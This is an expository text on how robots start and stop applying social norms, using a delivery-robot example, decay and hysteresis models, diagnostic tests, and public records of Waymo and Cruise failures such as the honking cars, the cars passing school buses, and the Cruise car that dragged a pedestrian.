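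Their robot uses rules such as "if the distance is low, the situation is very likely to be personal" and "if the situation is personal, keep a low volume of voice". A medium distance suggests a social situation and a medium volume. Each rule counts to the degree that its condition is true, and the robot combines the results into one setting. In a simplified version with invented volumes of 50 decibels for "low" and 60 for "medium", the robot at 2 meters would speak at:

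$$0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 60 = 52 \text{ decibels}$$

Its voice therefore rises gradually as it moves away, with no sudden jump at a fixed distance.

Averaging suits vague words but not doubt about the room, because a blend of two rooms' volumes could be wrong in both.

In the simulation by Criado and colleagues, risk is the share of squares around the fireman that are on fire, and he can see all of them. The 0.5 for "risky" therefore measures how well the word fits his situation, although they treat it as a degree of certainty. More information about the fire around him would not settle whether his situation is risky.

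Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad also let the robot adapt the meaning of words such as "medium" to a community. Each word is fully true within a range of values and gradually less true on either side. Once the robot has collected enough observations, it shifts the middle of this range toward the observed average and adjusts the width toward the standard deviation. If people in the building usually talk at a distance of 1.2 meters, the middle of the range for "medium" moves toward 1.2 meters.

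In simulations, the robot learned suitable behavior for a society from relatively little data. But average behavior can mislead the robot, since people in a crowded elevator stand close together without approving of it.

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad also had 25 adults talk with two versions of Nao. People found the conversations with the norm-aware version more positive and enjoyable, and trusted it more. That version also greeted them, followed their gaze and brought up topics on its own, so the ratings don't show what the fuzzy rules contributed. The robot did not learn word meanings during this experiment because the researchers had switched that feature off.

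### What an unsure robot learns

A robot can act sensibly in a doorway and still learn the wrong norms there. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle simulated two agents that moved from a library into a boardroom and learned which actions people permit in each. For observations, the agents received people's answers from an earlier survey. One agent always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the threshold and so counted its observations there toward both rooms, to different degrees.

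| Permission | Share of people who agreed | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

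The agent that was unsure of the context overestimated how acceptable people find talking in the library, because everyone in the survey permitted talking in the boardroom. It also formed a belief about drinking in the library, although none of the evidence for that belief came from there. The other agent correctly kept an interval of [0, 1] for drinking in the library, which represents complete uncertainty.

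The survey provided a share of agreement for ten of the permissions. The sure agent's interval contains that share for all ten. The unsure agent's interval does not contain it for six, and in three of those cases it is off by 0.03 or less.

The unsure agent's interval for talking in the library is also narrower (0.21 wide, compared with 0.37) because observations that count toward both rooms give it more data for each. A robot that asks only about norms with wide intervals would therefore be less likely to ask about this one, which it has learned wrongly. Sarathy and colleagues had expected doubt about the context to make the agent less certain of the norms, and the extra data to narrow its intervals. For talking in the library, the extra data had the larger effect.

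These are single simulated runs, and the researchers chose how unsure the agent would be and for how long, so the size of the error can't be used to predict what would happen in a real building. The direction of the error is easier to trust, because any method that counts one room's observations toward another will make the norms it learns for the two rooms more similar.

Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an agent could compare its intervals with what people say and then correct its beliefs or improve how it recognizes contexts. The delivery robot could also set aside its observations from the doorway until it is well inside one room, and then decide where each one belongs. If people behave differently in the doorway than in either room, the robot needs a separate entry for the doorway.

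## Deciding when an active norm should stop applying

The delivery robot must eventually deactivate the library's norms. The obvious method is to keep a norm active only while the robot sees the cues that activated it, such as bookshelves and readers for "keep your volume down", but this can fail in two ways. If a shelf hides the only reader, the cue disappears while the norm still applies. If a cleaner forgets to take away a "wet floor" sign, the cue remains after the floor has dried and the norm about driving slowly has stopped applying.

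A robot that sees someone reading has good evidence that it is in a library, but no longer seeing that person is much weaker evidence that it has left, because the person may be behind a shelf or the robot may be facing a wall. The robot therefore needs a separate rule for switching norms off. A designer can store an end condition with each norm, let activation fade over time, or have the robot reset its norms at a boundary such as a doorway.

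### Writing the end into the norm

Software that monitors whether agents obey norms has to know which norms to check at each moment. Alvarez-Napagao, Aldewereld and colleagues, in *Normative Monitoring*, a 2010 workshop paper, therefore give each norm separate conditions for starting and ending. In their example, a norm against breaking traffic rules starts when somebody in the role of driver is driving and ends when that person stops. A third condition, the maintenance condition, states what the driver must keep true in between. (Despite its name, it does not keep the norm active. If it fails, the driver has violated the norm.)

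Each time the start condition becomes true, the monitor creates an instance of the norm for that driver. Alvarez-Napagao (2015), in *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures*, stresses that a norm and its instances end differently. When the courier leaves the library, one instance of the volume norm ends, but the norm stays in the store for the next visit. If the library abolishes the rule, the norm itself must be removed from the store.

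Alvarez-Napagao also points out that conditional norms are ambiguous. "In the library, be quiet" can mean "be quiet as long as you are in the library" or "be quiet from the moment you enter, until something ends the duty." The first reading needs no end condition, but the robot loses the norm if it briefly loses track of where it is. Soar's elaboration rules would work this way. Under the second reading, which he adopts, the norm stays active even when a reader is hidden from view, but it stays active indefinitely if the robot misses the event that should end it.

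For the delivery robot, the entries might look like this:

| Norm | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your volume down | The robot enters the library | The robot leaves the library |
| Wait for a pause before speaking | A meeting begins | The meeting breaks up |
| Drive slowly here | The robot sees the "wet floor" sign | The floor is dry |
| Return the borrowed key | The robot takes the key | The key is back at the front desk |
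| Don't repeat what you heard | The robot hears something confidential | Somebody entitled to do so makes it public |

The wording of the last column matters because if the volume norm ended when no readers were in sight, the robot would make the same mistake as before with the hidden reader. The condition for the sign has to be about the floor. A robot that can't tell whether a floor is wet could ask a member of staff after an hour.

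The key norm and the volume norm also differ in whether complying once ends them. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) separates achievement obligations, which someone must fulfill once within a period, from maintenance obligations, which hold throughout it. The duty to return the key is an achievement obligation and ends when the key is returned, while the duty to be quiet is a maintenance obligation and continues after a moment of silence. If a designer applied the achievement rule to both, the robot would stop following the volume norm after being quiet once.

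In Alvarez-Napagao's thesis, a norm instance cannot become active again once somebody has violated it. This restriction comes from the logic he chose so that planning software could use the norms. A courier robot that beeped once in the library would then have no active volume norm for the rest of its visit. To avoid this, he lets the system create a new instance if the violation happens before the end condition is true.

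End conditions are precise, but someone has to write one for every norm. The monitor also receives its facts directly, as a stream of events such as "this person is driving", whereas the robot has to infer from its sensors that a meeting has ended.

### Letting activation fade

Decay does not require the designer to say what ends each norm. Robots already use it for maps. One method that *Identifying robust landmarks in feature-based maps* (2018) describes gives each feature a fixed lifetime, renews it at every sighting and deletes the feature when the time runs out. *PreSIST* (2026) lists several methods in which the probability that an object is still there falls with the time since the robot last saw it. (The base level in ACT-R also decays, but it depends on when the robot last used a norm, not on when it last saw a cue.)

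Suppose the volume norm has an activation of 1 while its cues are visible. After each step without cues, the robot multiplies this activation by a fixed factor $f$, so after $k$ such steps the activation is $f^k$. The norm lapses when the activation falls below 0.3.

| Steps without cues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
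| Factor 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With a decay factor of 0.8, the norm doesn't lapse until the sixth step after the courier robot leaves the library, so the robot may still be whispering when it reaches the café counter. With a factor of 0.5, the norm lapses on the second step. But it then also lapses if a shelf hides the readers for two steps, leaving nothing to keep the robot's volume down while it is still in the library.

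No factor $f$ avoids both errors. The norm stays active through two steps behind the shelf only if $f^2 \geq 0.3$, so $f$ must be at least about 0.55, but it lapses within two steps of leaving only if $f^2 < 0.3$. A differently shaped curve would not help either, because any rule based only on the time since the last cue has to treat the two cases alike. If the norm must stay active for four steps behind a shelf, it will also stay active for at least four steps in the café.

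The robot can better judge whether a norm still applies if it knows why it sees no cues. Suppose that, with a clear view, it sees a reader in 90% of looks inside the library and 10% of looks elsewhere. If it has a clear view and sees no reader, the odds that it is in the library fall by a factor of nine. If a shelf blocks its view, it would see no reader in either place, so the odds should not change. Decay should therefore pause while something blocks the view, although this requires the robot to recognize that its view is blocked.

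Some norms lapse and return, such as those for a weekly meeting. *Perpetua* (2025) models objects that come and go by combining one set of filters for disappearance with another for reappearance, and it can predict whether an object will be present later. A similar model could learn when meetings usually end. Decay cannot deactivate the norm from the forgotten sign, however, because the activation returns to 1 every time the robot sees the sign.

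### Separate thresholds for on and off

Decay can also make a norm switch on and off repeatedly when the evidence hovers around the threshold. In the earlier example of the courier in the doorway, the penalties are 10 for speaking in the library and 2 for silence in the boardroom. If the robot can't ask where it is, it should follow the norm against speaking when the probability of the library is above 1/6, or about 0.17. If its estimate runs 0.15, 0.18, 0.14, 0.19, 0.15, 0.18, the norm switches on or off at every step, although the robot hasn't moved.

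When a system switches on and off at a single threshold, small errors in its estimates can make it alternate between the two states. The usual remedy, which control engineers have long used, is hysteresis. The threshold for switching on is set higher than the threshold for switching off. *Eureka* (2026) applies hysteresis to a system of AI agents for scientific research that chooses between a generic and a specialized way of working.

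Suppose the courier switches the norm on when its estimate rises above 0.25 and off when it falls below 0.10. None of the six estimates crosses either threshold, so the norm stays as it was. In general, if errors never move the estimate by more than $e$ in either direction, a gap wider than $2e$ between the thresholds prevents errors alone from switching the norm back and forth.

Within the gap, the robot can choose the action with the higher expected penalty. Just above 0.10, a robot whose norm is still active stays silent at an expected penalty of 1.8, although speaking would have an expected penalty of 1. Just below 0.25, a robot whose norm is still inactive speaks at an expected penalty of 2.5, although silence would have an expected penalty of 1.5. A designer should therefore make the gap only as wide as the noise requires.

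Two robots side by side in the doorway between the library and the boardroom could behave differently, because the one that came from the library is still quiet and the other isn't. This seems acceptable for a few seconds. It is less acceptable if the boardroom's wall of books is too weak a cue to activate the library's norms but strong enough to keep them active throughout a meeting.

### Resetting at a boundary

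The robot can use doorways to detect that it has left a room, which decay alone cannot show. Suppose it uses a slow decay factor of 0.95 inside a room, so that the volume norm stays active for up to 23 steps without cues, such as when a shelf hides them. When the robot's map shows that it has gone through a doorway, it multiplies the activation by 0.2, which deactivates the norm immediately by bringing any value below the 0.3 cutoff.

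This works only if the robot ignores cues from the room it has left. Otherwise, one look back at the shelves through the open door returns the activation to 1. If the boundary detector reports a doorway that isn't there, the next visible reader restores the norm, but if it misses a real one, the norm can stay active for another 23 steps, much longer than with a factor of 0.8. Reporting too many doorways is therefore better than reporting too few.

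People perceive the end of a meeting even without a physical boundary such as a doorway. According to event segmentation theory, a psychological account described in *Organisation of event files*, people keep a mental model of the current event and use it to predict what comes next. When those predictions become inaccurate enough, people experience a boundary and reset or update the model. *Knock, knock*, a 2026 study, adds that changes in place, time, goals or the people involved can trigger an update. People also agree closely about where the boundaries fall. *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment* cites experiments in which viewers of short films marked similar breakpoints, and others in which people's choices remained consistent a year later.

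The courier could use the same principle in the boardroom. During a presentation, it would predict that one person speaks at a time and the others stay seated. When people stand up and start several conversations, both predictions fail. A dropped glass could also cause this for a moment, so the robot should wait until the predictions have failed for several seconds. Even then, it should check what is happening before it stops applying the norm of waiting for a pause, because people may have stood up only to see the screen better.

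It is less certain that people clear their memories at a boundary. *Doorways do not always cause forgetting* summarizes and challenges earlier research suggesting that people forget information from the previous room when they walk through a real, virtual or imagined doorway. *Visual event boundaries trigger forgetting despite active maintenance in visual working memory* reports that people forgot even things they were actively trying to keep in mind. In *Knock, knock*, however, doorways weakened but did not eliminate the temporary links between what people saw and how they responded.

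Earlier research found that people remember a list of words better if they learn it in two rooms instead of one. In *Walking through doorways helps remembering, but not for long*, Crockett, Parra and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate this in two experiments, but only one showed a benefit. That benefit was limited to words near the boundary between rooms and soon disappeared when people walked through more rooms before the test.

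These experiments are about words, objects and responses, not norms. They support using boundaries as a signal, since people detect them reliably, but they don't show that people stop following a room's norms when they leave it. In the research on littering, attention to what people approve of still affected behavior in a different place. The better argument for a reset is the practical one that the robot's map and its stored norms both change at the boundary.

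### Cues that bring a finished norm back

A norm the robot has switched off can become active again when its old cue appears. Psychologists study a similar problem in prospective memory, the memory for things one intends to do later. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives the example of someone who has already bought bread but buys more when passing the shop again.

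*Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* describes a typical experiment, in which people do a task such as sorting digits and press a special key whenever a certain symbol appears. The experimenter then tells them the special task is over but keeps showing the symbol. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, the cues appeared only after the experimenter had canceled the task, so nobody had practiced responding to them. Some participants still responded, and more did so when the cue had a bright red or blue background.

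*Automaticity and Control in Prospective Memory* reports a computer simulation of such errors. When the model stopped monitoring for the old cues but kept the links from them to the old response, it still gave that response to them on 9.4% of trials. Halving the strength of the links reduced the rate to 0.2%, although the model still reacted slightly more slowly to the old cues than to others.

When a norm stops applying, the delivery robot should keep the norm's link to its context only if it will need the norm again. If staff ask it to use the boardroom's side door today because of a broken hinge, it should delete the link between the door and that instruction once the hinge is fixed. It must keep the link between the library and the volume norm, because weakening that link after each visit would make the robot noisier on the next one.

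### Duties that outlast the room

Suppose the courier robot is in the boardroom when the head of department says that a colleague is about to lose her job, and asks everyone to keep it confidential. The duty starts in the boardroom but matters mostly outside it. A reset at the door would cancel the duty just as the robot reaches people who don't know the news. Decay would also end the duty too early. With a factor of 0.8, the robot would be free to repeat the news on its sixth step down the corridor.

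A duty like this needs an end condition that doesn't mention the place where it began. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, give a logical account of duties that an action creates. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again. They build on a form of rule that Raymond Reiter devised for ordinary facts:

$$F_{\text{after}} \equiv \gamma^{+} \lor (F_{\text{before}} \land \neg \gamma^{-})$$

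A fact $F$ is true after an action if the action makes it true ($\gamma^{+}$), or if it was true before and the action does not make it false ($\gamma^{-}$). In the extension, obligations also persist until something explicitly stops them. Hearing the news in confidence would start the courier's duty, and a public announcement would stop it. Rolling through a doorway would do neither, so the duty would stay as it was.

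The robot doesn't need to consider the colleague's confidence every time it plans a route. It can store the duty of secrecy with its other prohibitions and check them before it tells anyone about the colleague. The list will grow with every meeting, because many confidences have no clear end. The designer could also have the robot delete anything it overhears and doesn't need for its work, so that the robot can't repeat it.

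Some duties begin when a setting ends. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital doctor who must sign a patient's diagnostic report within 12 hours of discharge. The paper's system gives each obligation a start time and a deadline, and tracks whether it is active, fulfilled or violated.

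The courier might likewise have to collect the cups within half an hour of a meeting's end. The end of the meeting then stops the norm about waiting for a pause and starts the duty to collect the cups, so at each such event the robot has to check which norms begin as well as which ones end. If the robot misses the deadline, the cups are still on the table and people still expect it to remove them. The designer should therefore end that duty when the cups are gone, not when the half hour is up.

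## Missed, spurious and stale activations in robot behavior

The delivery robot can make three kinds of mistake when starting and ending norms. In a missed activation, a norm applies but isn't active. In a spurious activation, a norm is active in a situation where it doesn't apply. In a stale activation, a norm stays active after it has stopped applying because the situation changed.

Suppose the courier carries a parcel through the library and then goes to the café. Here is what might happen to one norm, "keep your volume down":

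| Minute | Where the courier is | Norm applies | Norm is active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor | No | No | Correct |
| 2 | Library, among the computers | Yes | No | Missed |
| 3 | Library, among the shelves | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 4 | Café, just after leaving the library | No | Yes | Stale |
| 5 | Café counter | No | No | Correct |
| 6 | Café, beside a shelf of cookbooks | No | Yes | Spurious |

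The robot whispers in the café in minutes 4 and 6, and a customer would see the same mistake both times. In both cases the norm is active where it doesn't apply, but in minute 4 it is stale, which needs a different repair. The designer should fix the minute 4 error by changing what switches the norm off, and the minute 6 error by changing what switches it on, since a few cookbooks were enough to activate it.

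A norm that lapses too early counts as missed from that moment, even if the robot followed it at first.

### Causes and signatures

Each error can begin at any stage of the robot's work with norms.

| Stage | Missed | Spurious | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A pillar hides the speaker, so the robot doesn't notice the meeting | The robot takes the boardroom's books for the library's | The robot doesn't notice that the meeting has broken up |
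| Storage | Nobody recorded the norm for couriers | The entry lacks a condition, such as "when there are slides" | The store still contains a rule that the staff have dropped |
| Retrieval | Irrelevant cues take weight from the relevant ones | Habit brings up a norm from another job | Recent use keeps the old norm's activation high |
| Lapse | The norm switches off while a shelf hides the readers | An old cue brings back a finished norm | The norm fades too slowly, or the robot misses the doorway |

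A robot that has missed a norm behaves as it would where the norm doesn't apply. It doesn't hesitate, lower its voice a little or look for another way to reach its goal. If the norm was a prohibition, people may see the robot break it. A missed prescription, such as calling out a customer's name, can be harder to notice because the only visible sign may be that the customer is still waiting.

A spurious norm makes the robot do something nobody wanted, or stops it from doing something useful, when a particular cue appears. The courier will whisper every time it passes the cookbooks, and will stop whispering if somebody covers the shelf. A stale norm makes the robot behave in a way that would have been right in the previous room. This error is most likely just after the context changes, and a robot that has spent all morning in the café won't make it.

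Partial compliance with a norm is usually evidence that the robot did not miss it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives an example from driving. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop. The car slowed because it had detected the water, so the fault lay in how it responded.

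### Four reasons for talking in the library

Suppose the courier arrives from the café and announces "Parcel for Dr. Lee" at full volume in the library. It may have failed to activate the norm about volume. The norm may have been active, but the courier gave more weight to the parcel, which is labeled "urgent". It may have tried to whisper through a speaker whose volume control is stuck. Or it may have misheard a reader's "Can you pick that up?" as "Can you speak up?" and made an exception that would have been reasonable if the reader had asked for it.

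Each explanation calls for a different repair. More reliable cues for the library will not fix a speaker, and a better microphone will not help a robot that ranks parcels above readers. The wrong repair may seem to work for a while. For example, a designer who thinks the robot missed the norm might add a large "Library" sign at the entrance, and the robot might then stay quiet for a week only because no urgent parcels arrived.

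### A diagnostic procedure

The engineer should start by repeating the run unchanged, with nobody speaking to the robot. If the loud announcement disappears, a misheard request is a likely explanation, and a recording of what the robot heard can confirm it. If the announcement recurs, four more tests can distinguish between the remaining explanations.

1. **Ask which norms the robot takes to apply.** If the robot has an explicit store, the engineer can read the list of active norms from its log.
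2. **Add a strong cue.** Seat more people with open books near the robot, for instance, or put up a sign with the room's name.
3. **Remove the competing goal.** Replace the urgent parcel with a trivial message, such as the time of day.
4. **Repeat after a change of place.** Start the robot in the library instead of bringing it in from the café.

The table includes one more possibility, which is that the café's norm about speaking up over the noise has stayed active.

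| Explanation | Norms in the log | Strong cue | Trivial message | Start in the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot missed the volume norm | No volume norm | Quiet | Loud | Loud |
| The parcel outweighed the norm | Volume norm | Loud | Quiet | Loud |
| The volume control is stuck | Volume norm | Loud | Loud | Loud |
| The café's norm is stale | Café norm | Uncertain | Loud | Quiet |

These results are expected in simple cases, and each test has a weakness. A log is a good guide if the robot really chooses its actions from the listed norms. If a language model does the planning, asking it which norms apply prompts it to consider norms, so it may name one that did not affect its plan. The engineer should ask after running the other tests, or ask a separate copy of the model.

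The added cue should be a fact about the room, not the rule itself. Stating the rule might also make the robot give it more weight, and the test could not then distinguish a missed norm from an outweighed one.

The third test needs a trivial message because a robot with nothing to announce stays quiet whatever its norms are. If the courier robot whispers the time but shouts about the parcel, it has the norm of keeping quiet and is weighing that norm against the delivery.

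One run per test is rarely enough. In the earlier example of spreading activation, the robot retrieved "keep quiet" 72% of the time. Even if a test or repair changes nothing, that robot has a 19% chance (0.72⁵) of being quiet five times in a row. The chance of ten quiet runs in a row is only about 4%, so ten quiet runs are much better evidence that something has changed.

Outsiders usually can't run such tests on a commercial vehicle, so they depend on the company's data. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each possible violation involving a school bus, including at least the 30 seconds before and after it, and a brief explanation of the software's decisions. Where the video didn't fully explain the car's behavior, NHTSA also requested views of what the software had perceived and planned.

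Several driverless car failures have public records of this kind. Most involved traffic rules or safety functions rather than informal norms, but the cars faced the same problem of matching a rule to a situation.

### Cars that honked at each other

In August 2024, Waymo's cars kept people awake by honking in a San Francisco lot where the company parked them at night. Randol White, who lived next to the lot, had heard the honking at all hours for two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024).

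ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars honked because of software meant to prevent low-speed collisions. A person would also honk at a driver who was backing out of a parking space without seeing them. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* adds that the cars honked when another vehicle reversed toward them, which set off chain reactions in a lot full of maneuvering robotaxis.

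This is an example of a spurious activation. The cars seem to have perceived the situation correctly, because other cars were reversing toward them. But honking is meant to alert a driver who hasn't noticed you, and the reversing cars had no drivers. The rule apparently lacked a condition, such as "if there may be a person at the wheel", so the fault was in the rule the designers had stored.

The published explanations also leave open the possibility that the horn might have had some use even between driverless cars, for example if the approaching car could detect the sound. In that case, the problem would be that a norm about quiet at night was missing or carried too little weight. An engineer could test this by having a person reverse a car toward a parked Waymo car at noon and again at midnight. If the horn sounds both times, the software probably doesn't take the time of day into account.

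Waymo made two software changes that stopped the honking "for a while", according to Pena (2024) in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*. An executive also apologized to the residents on a livestream that one of them had set up to film the lot.

### Cars that passed stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and stay stopped. In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. An onlooker could easily have concluded that the cars had failed to recognize the buses, which would be a missed activation.

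In Atlanta on September 22, the Waymo car initially stopped, then drove around the front of the school bus, close to students who were getting off, and went past the extended stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The initial stop suggests a cause other than a missed norm, because a car that had missed the norm altogether would have had no obvious reason to stop.

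Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. These features already existed, but the problem began with a software release on August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

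If this account is right, a faulty prediction activated the norm "don't block priority vehicles". That norm didn't apply, since the bus had stopped for its passengers and not because of the car. The software then ranked this norm above staying put. The norm about stopping could have been active the whole time, so the case looks like a spurious activation followed by a weighing mistake rather than a missed activation.

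The repair fits this account. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over remaining stationary for a school bus. This change alone would not stop the software from wrongly concluding that the car was in the way, but that conclusion would no longer decide what the car did. The update also included other improvements around school buses. A short filing from the company is limited evidence, and it doesn't rule out that the norm about stopping lapsed too early in some of the encounters.

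Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior, none involving a collision, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations during the school year. Five of them came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may still have been waiting for the update.

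On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. The cause was different this time, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out.

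The question suggests that the software had identified the right norm and needed only to confirm that its condition held. After the wrong answer, the software treated the condition as unmet and missed the norm about stopping from then on. The car's movements were much the same as in Atlanta, but changing the ranking of norms could not have prevented this violation. The Safety Board has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No".

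On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The update may not have worked as intended, or it may have fixed only one of several reasons the cars pass school buses.

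### Cars that entered construction zones

The clearest missed activations in these records involve freeway construction. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The signs were the cue for the rule against entering, so the missed activation came from a fault in perception.

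On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. Although Waymo has the cars' data, it did not distinguish in its public filing between a missed norm and an outweighed one.

A passenger's account of a ride that month doesn't help separate them either. Elliot Slade told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that there were construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up. A car might speed up because it had missed the construction zone or because it was trying to get away from another hazard.

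Waymo's update dealt with both possible causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which is a sensible precaution when the context is uncertain. All the affected cars had the update by June 29.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited three cars that had entered a closed section of Route 101 and another that had tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said it was temporarily restricting freeway driving in its other markets too.

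### The Cruise car that moved again

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour and stopped within two seconds. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the cause, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the collision either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

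After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop and stay where it was, or move to the outermost lane, away from traffic, and stop there. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. The software estimated the pedestrian's position inaccurately, so it classified the frontal collision as a side collision and chose to pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But its map had a mislabeled lane edge, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misreading the collision.

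This is context-first activation with the wrong label. The label "side collision" activated a rule that didn't apply and left the applicable one inactive, so the car made a spurious and a missed activation at once. The evidence for this sequence is strong because Exponent examined the car's data frame by frame. Faults in perception and in the map caused the activation errors. The two rules may have been reasonable, so rewriting them would not have been the obvious fix.

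The car's final stop also shows how behavior can mislead an observer. Its software briefly detected the woman's legs but did not classify or track them. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Someone who saw only the stop might have thought the car had recognized a person underneath it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the regulator believed the company had failed to disclose that the car had moved again. Cruise paused its driving operations nationwide and recalled the software in November.

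### The missing stale case

None of these vehicle records contains a clear stale activation. The closest case is the Cruise collision, but the error there was in estimating the pedestrian's position, not in how long a rule lasts.

An outdated speed limit would be a better example. Suppose a car passes a sign that lowers the limit for roadwork, misses the sign that ends the restriction, and continues at the lower speed for several miles. Other drivers might be annoyed, but the car hasn't broken a rule that police are likely to enforce. Recalls and citations mostly concern danger, so they are unlikely to record cases where a norm keeps a vehicle too cautious for too long.

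Stale activations can be dangerous when the old norm is less cautious than the new one, as when a car keeps following a freeway's speed limit after leaving it. But an investigator who saw only that the car was speeding might record that it had missed the new limit. Both descriptions would be correct, since the old norm is stale and the new one is inactive. To find out whether the old norm contributed, the investigator would need to know how the car behaves on the same street when it hasn't come from the freeway.

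### Which errors people notice

White told the Los Angeles Times that he found the honking funny at first, before it had woken him on many nights. The neighbors needed no special knowledge to tell something was wrong, because the honking was conspicuous and nobody wanted it there.

The violations around school buses were visible too, but the evidence for them depended more on people and equipment already watching for violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to record passing vehicles, and Waymo found the earliest known case through its own monitoring. Five human drivers also broke the rule that morning, four by passing the bus before the Waymo car did and one by following it. The driver who followed may have taken the Waymo car's departure as a sign that it was all right to go, but the video can't confirm this.

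These records are complaints and citations, not experiments. They show which errors somebody could notice, but they can't show whether people object more to a robot that acts out of place than to one that fails to act.

Complaints would give the delivery robot's designer a similarly uneven picture. Readers will report a courier that shouts in the library, but a visitor whose guide robot failed to mention that the library was about to close may never learn that it should have. To find missed prescriptions, somebody has to list what the robot should have done on each visit and compare that with what it did.

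## Testing whether the right norms are active

Complaints reveal only some errors, so a building manager who has to approve the delivery robot needs to test it. The test needs an answer key listing which norms apply in each situation.

### Where the answer key comes from

An instruction is a norm only if enough of a community follows it and demands that others do too, so the answer key for the test has to come from the people in the building. Their disagreement limits how well a robot can score. In the survey behind Sarathy and colleagues' simulation, 42% of people allowed talking in the library. The best a robot can do on that question is side with the majority and treat talking as forbidden, and a randomly chosen person would still mark it wrong 42% of the time.

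If the tester uses the majority answer of a small panel as the answer key, a perfect score becomes possible, but the key can be wrong. If 80% of a community would give the same answer to a question, the majority of a three-person panel will give the other answer about 10% of the time, so a robot that always matched the community's majority would score only about 90%. With 15 people, the panel would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Opinion on talking in the library is more divided, so even a panel of 15 would pick the minority view about a quarter of the time.

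Kim and colleagues checked the language model that judges some of the robot's replies in their household benchmark. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three people on about 90% of the sampled items, roughly as often as the people agreed with each other. It also gave the same verdicts when it scored 273 recorded episodes again, which shows that it is consistent but doesn't rule out a systematic bias.

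The manager should therefore report contested questions separately. The robot should match the key on questions where nearly everyone agrees. On contested ones, it is fairer to check whether the robot recognizes the disagreement, for example whether it asks or chooses an action both sides accept.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the test has 1,000 situations and a norm applies in 100 of them. The robot activates the norm in 90 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900.

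| | Norm applies | Norm doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Robot activates it | 90 | 90 |
| Robot doesn't activate it | 10 | 810 |

The robot activates the norm in 90% of the cases where it applies (its recall) and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't (its false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 2.6 (1.28 + 1.28), much higher than the 1.44 that people achieved for prescriptions in Malle and colleagues' experiment. But 90 of the robot's 180 activations are wrong, so its precision, the share of activations that are correct, is only 50%.

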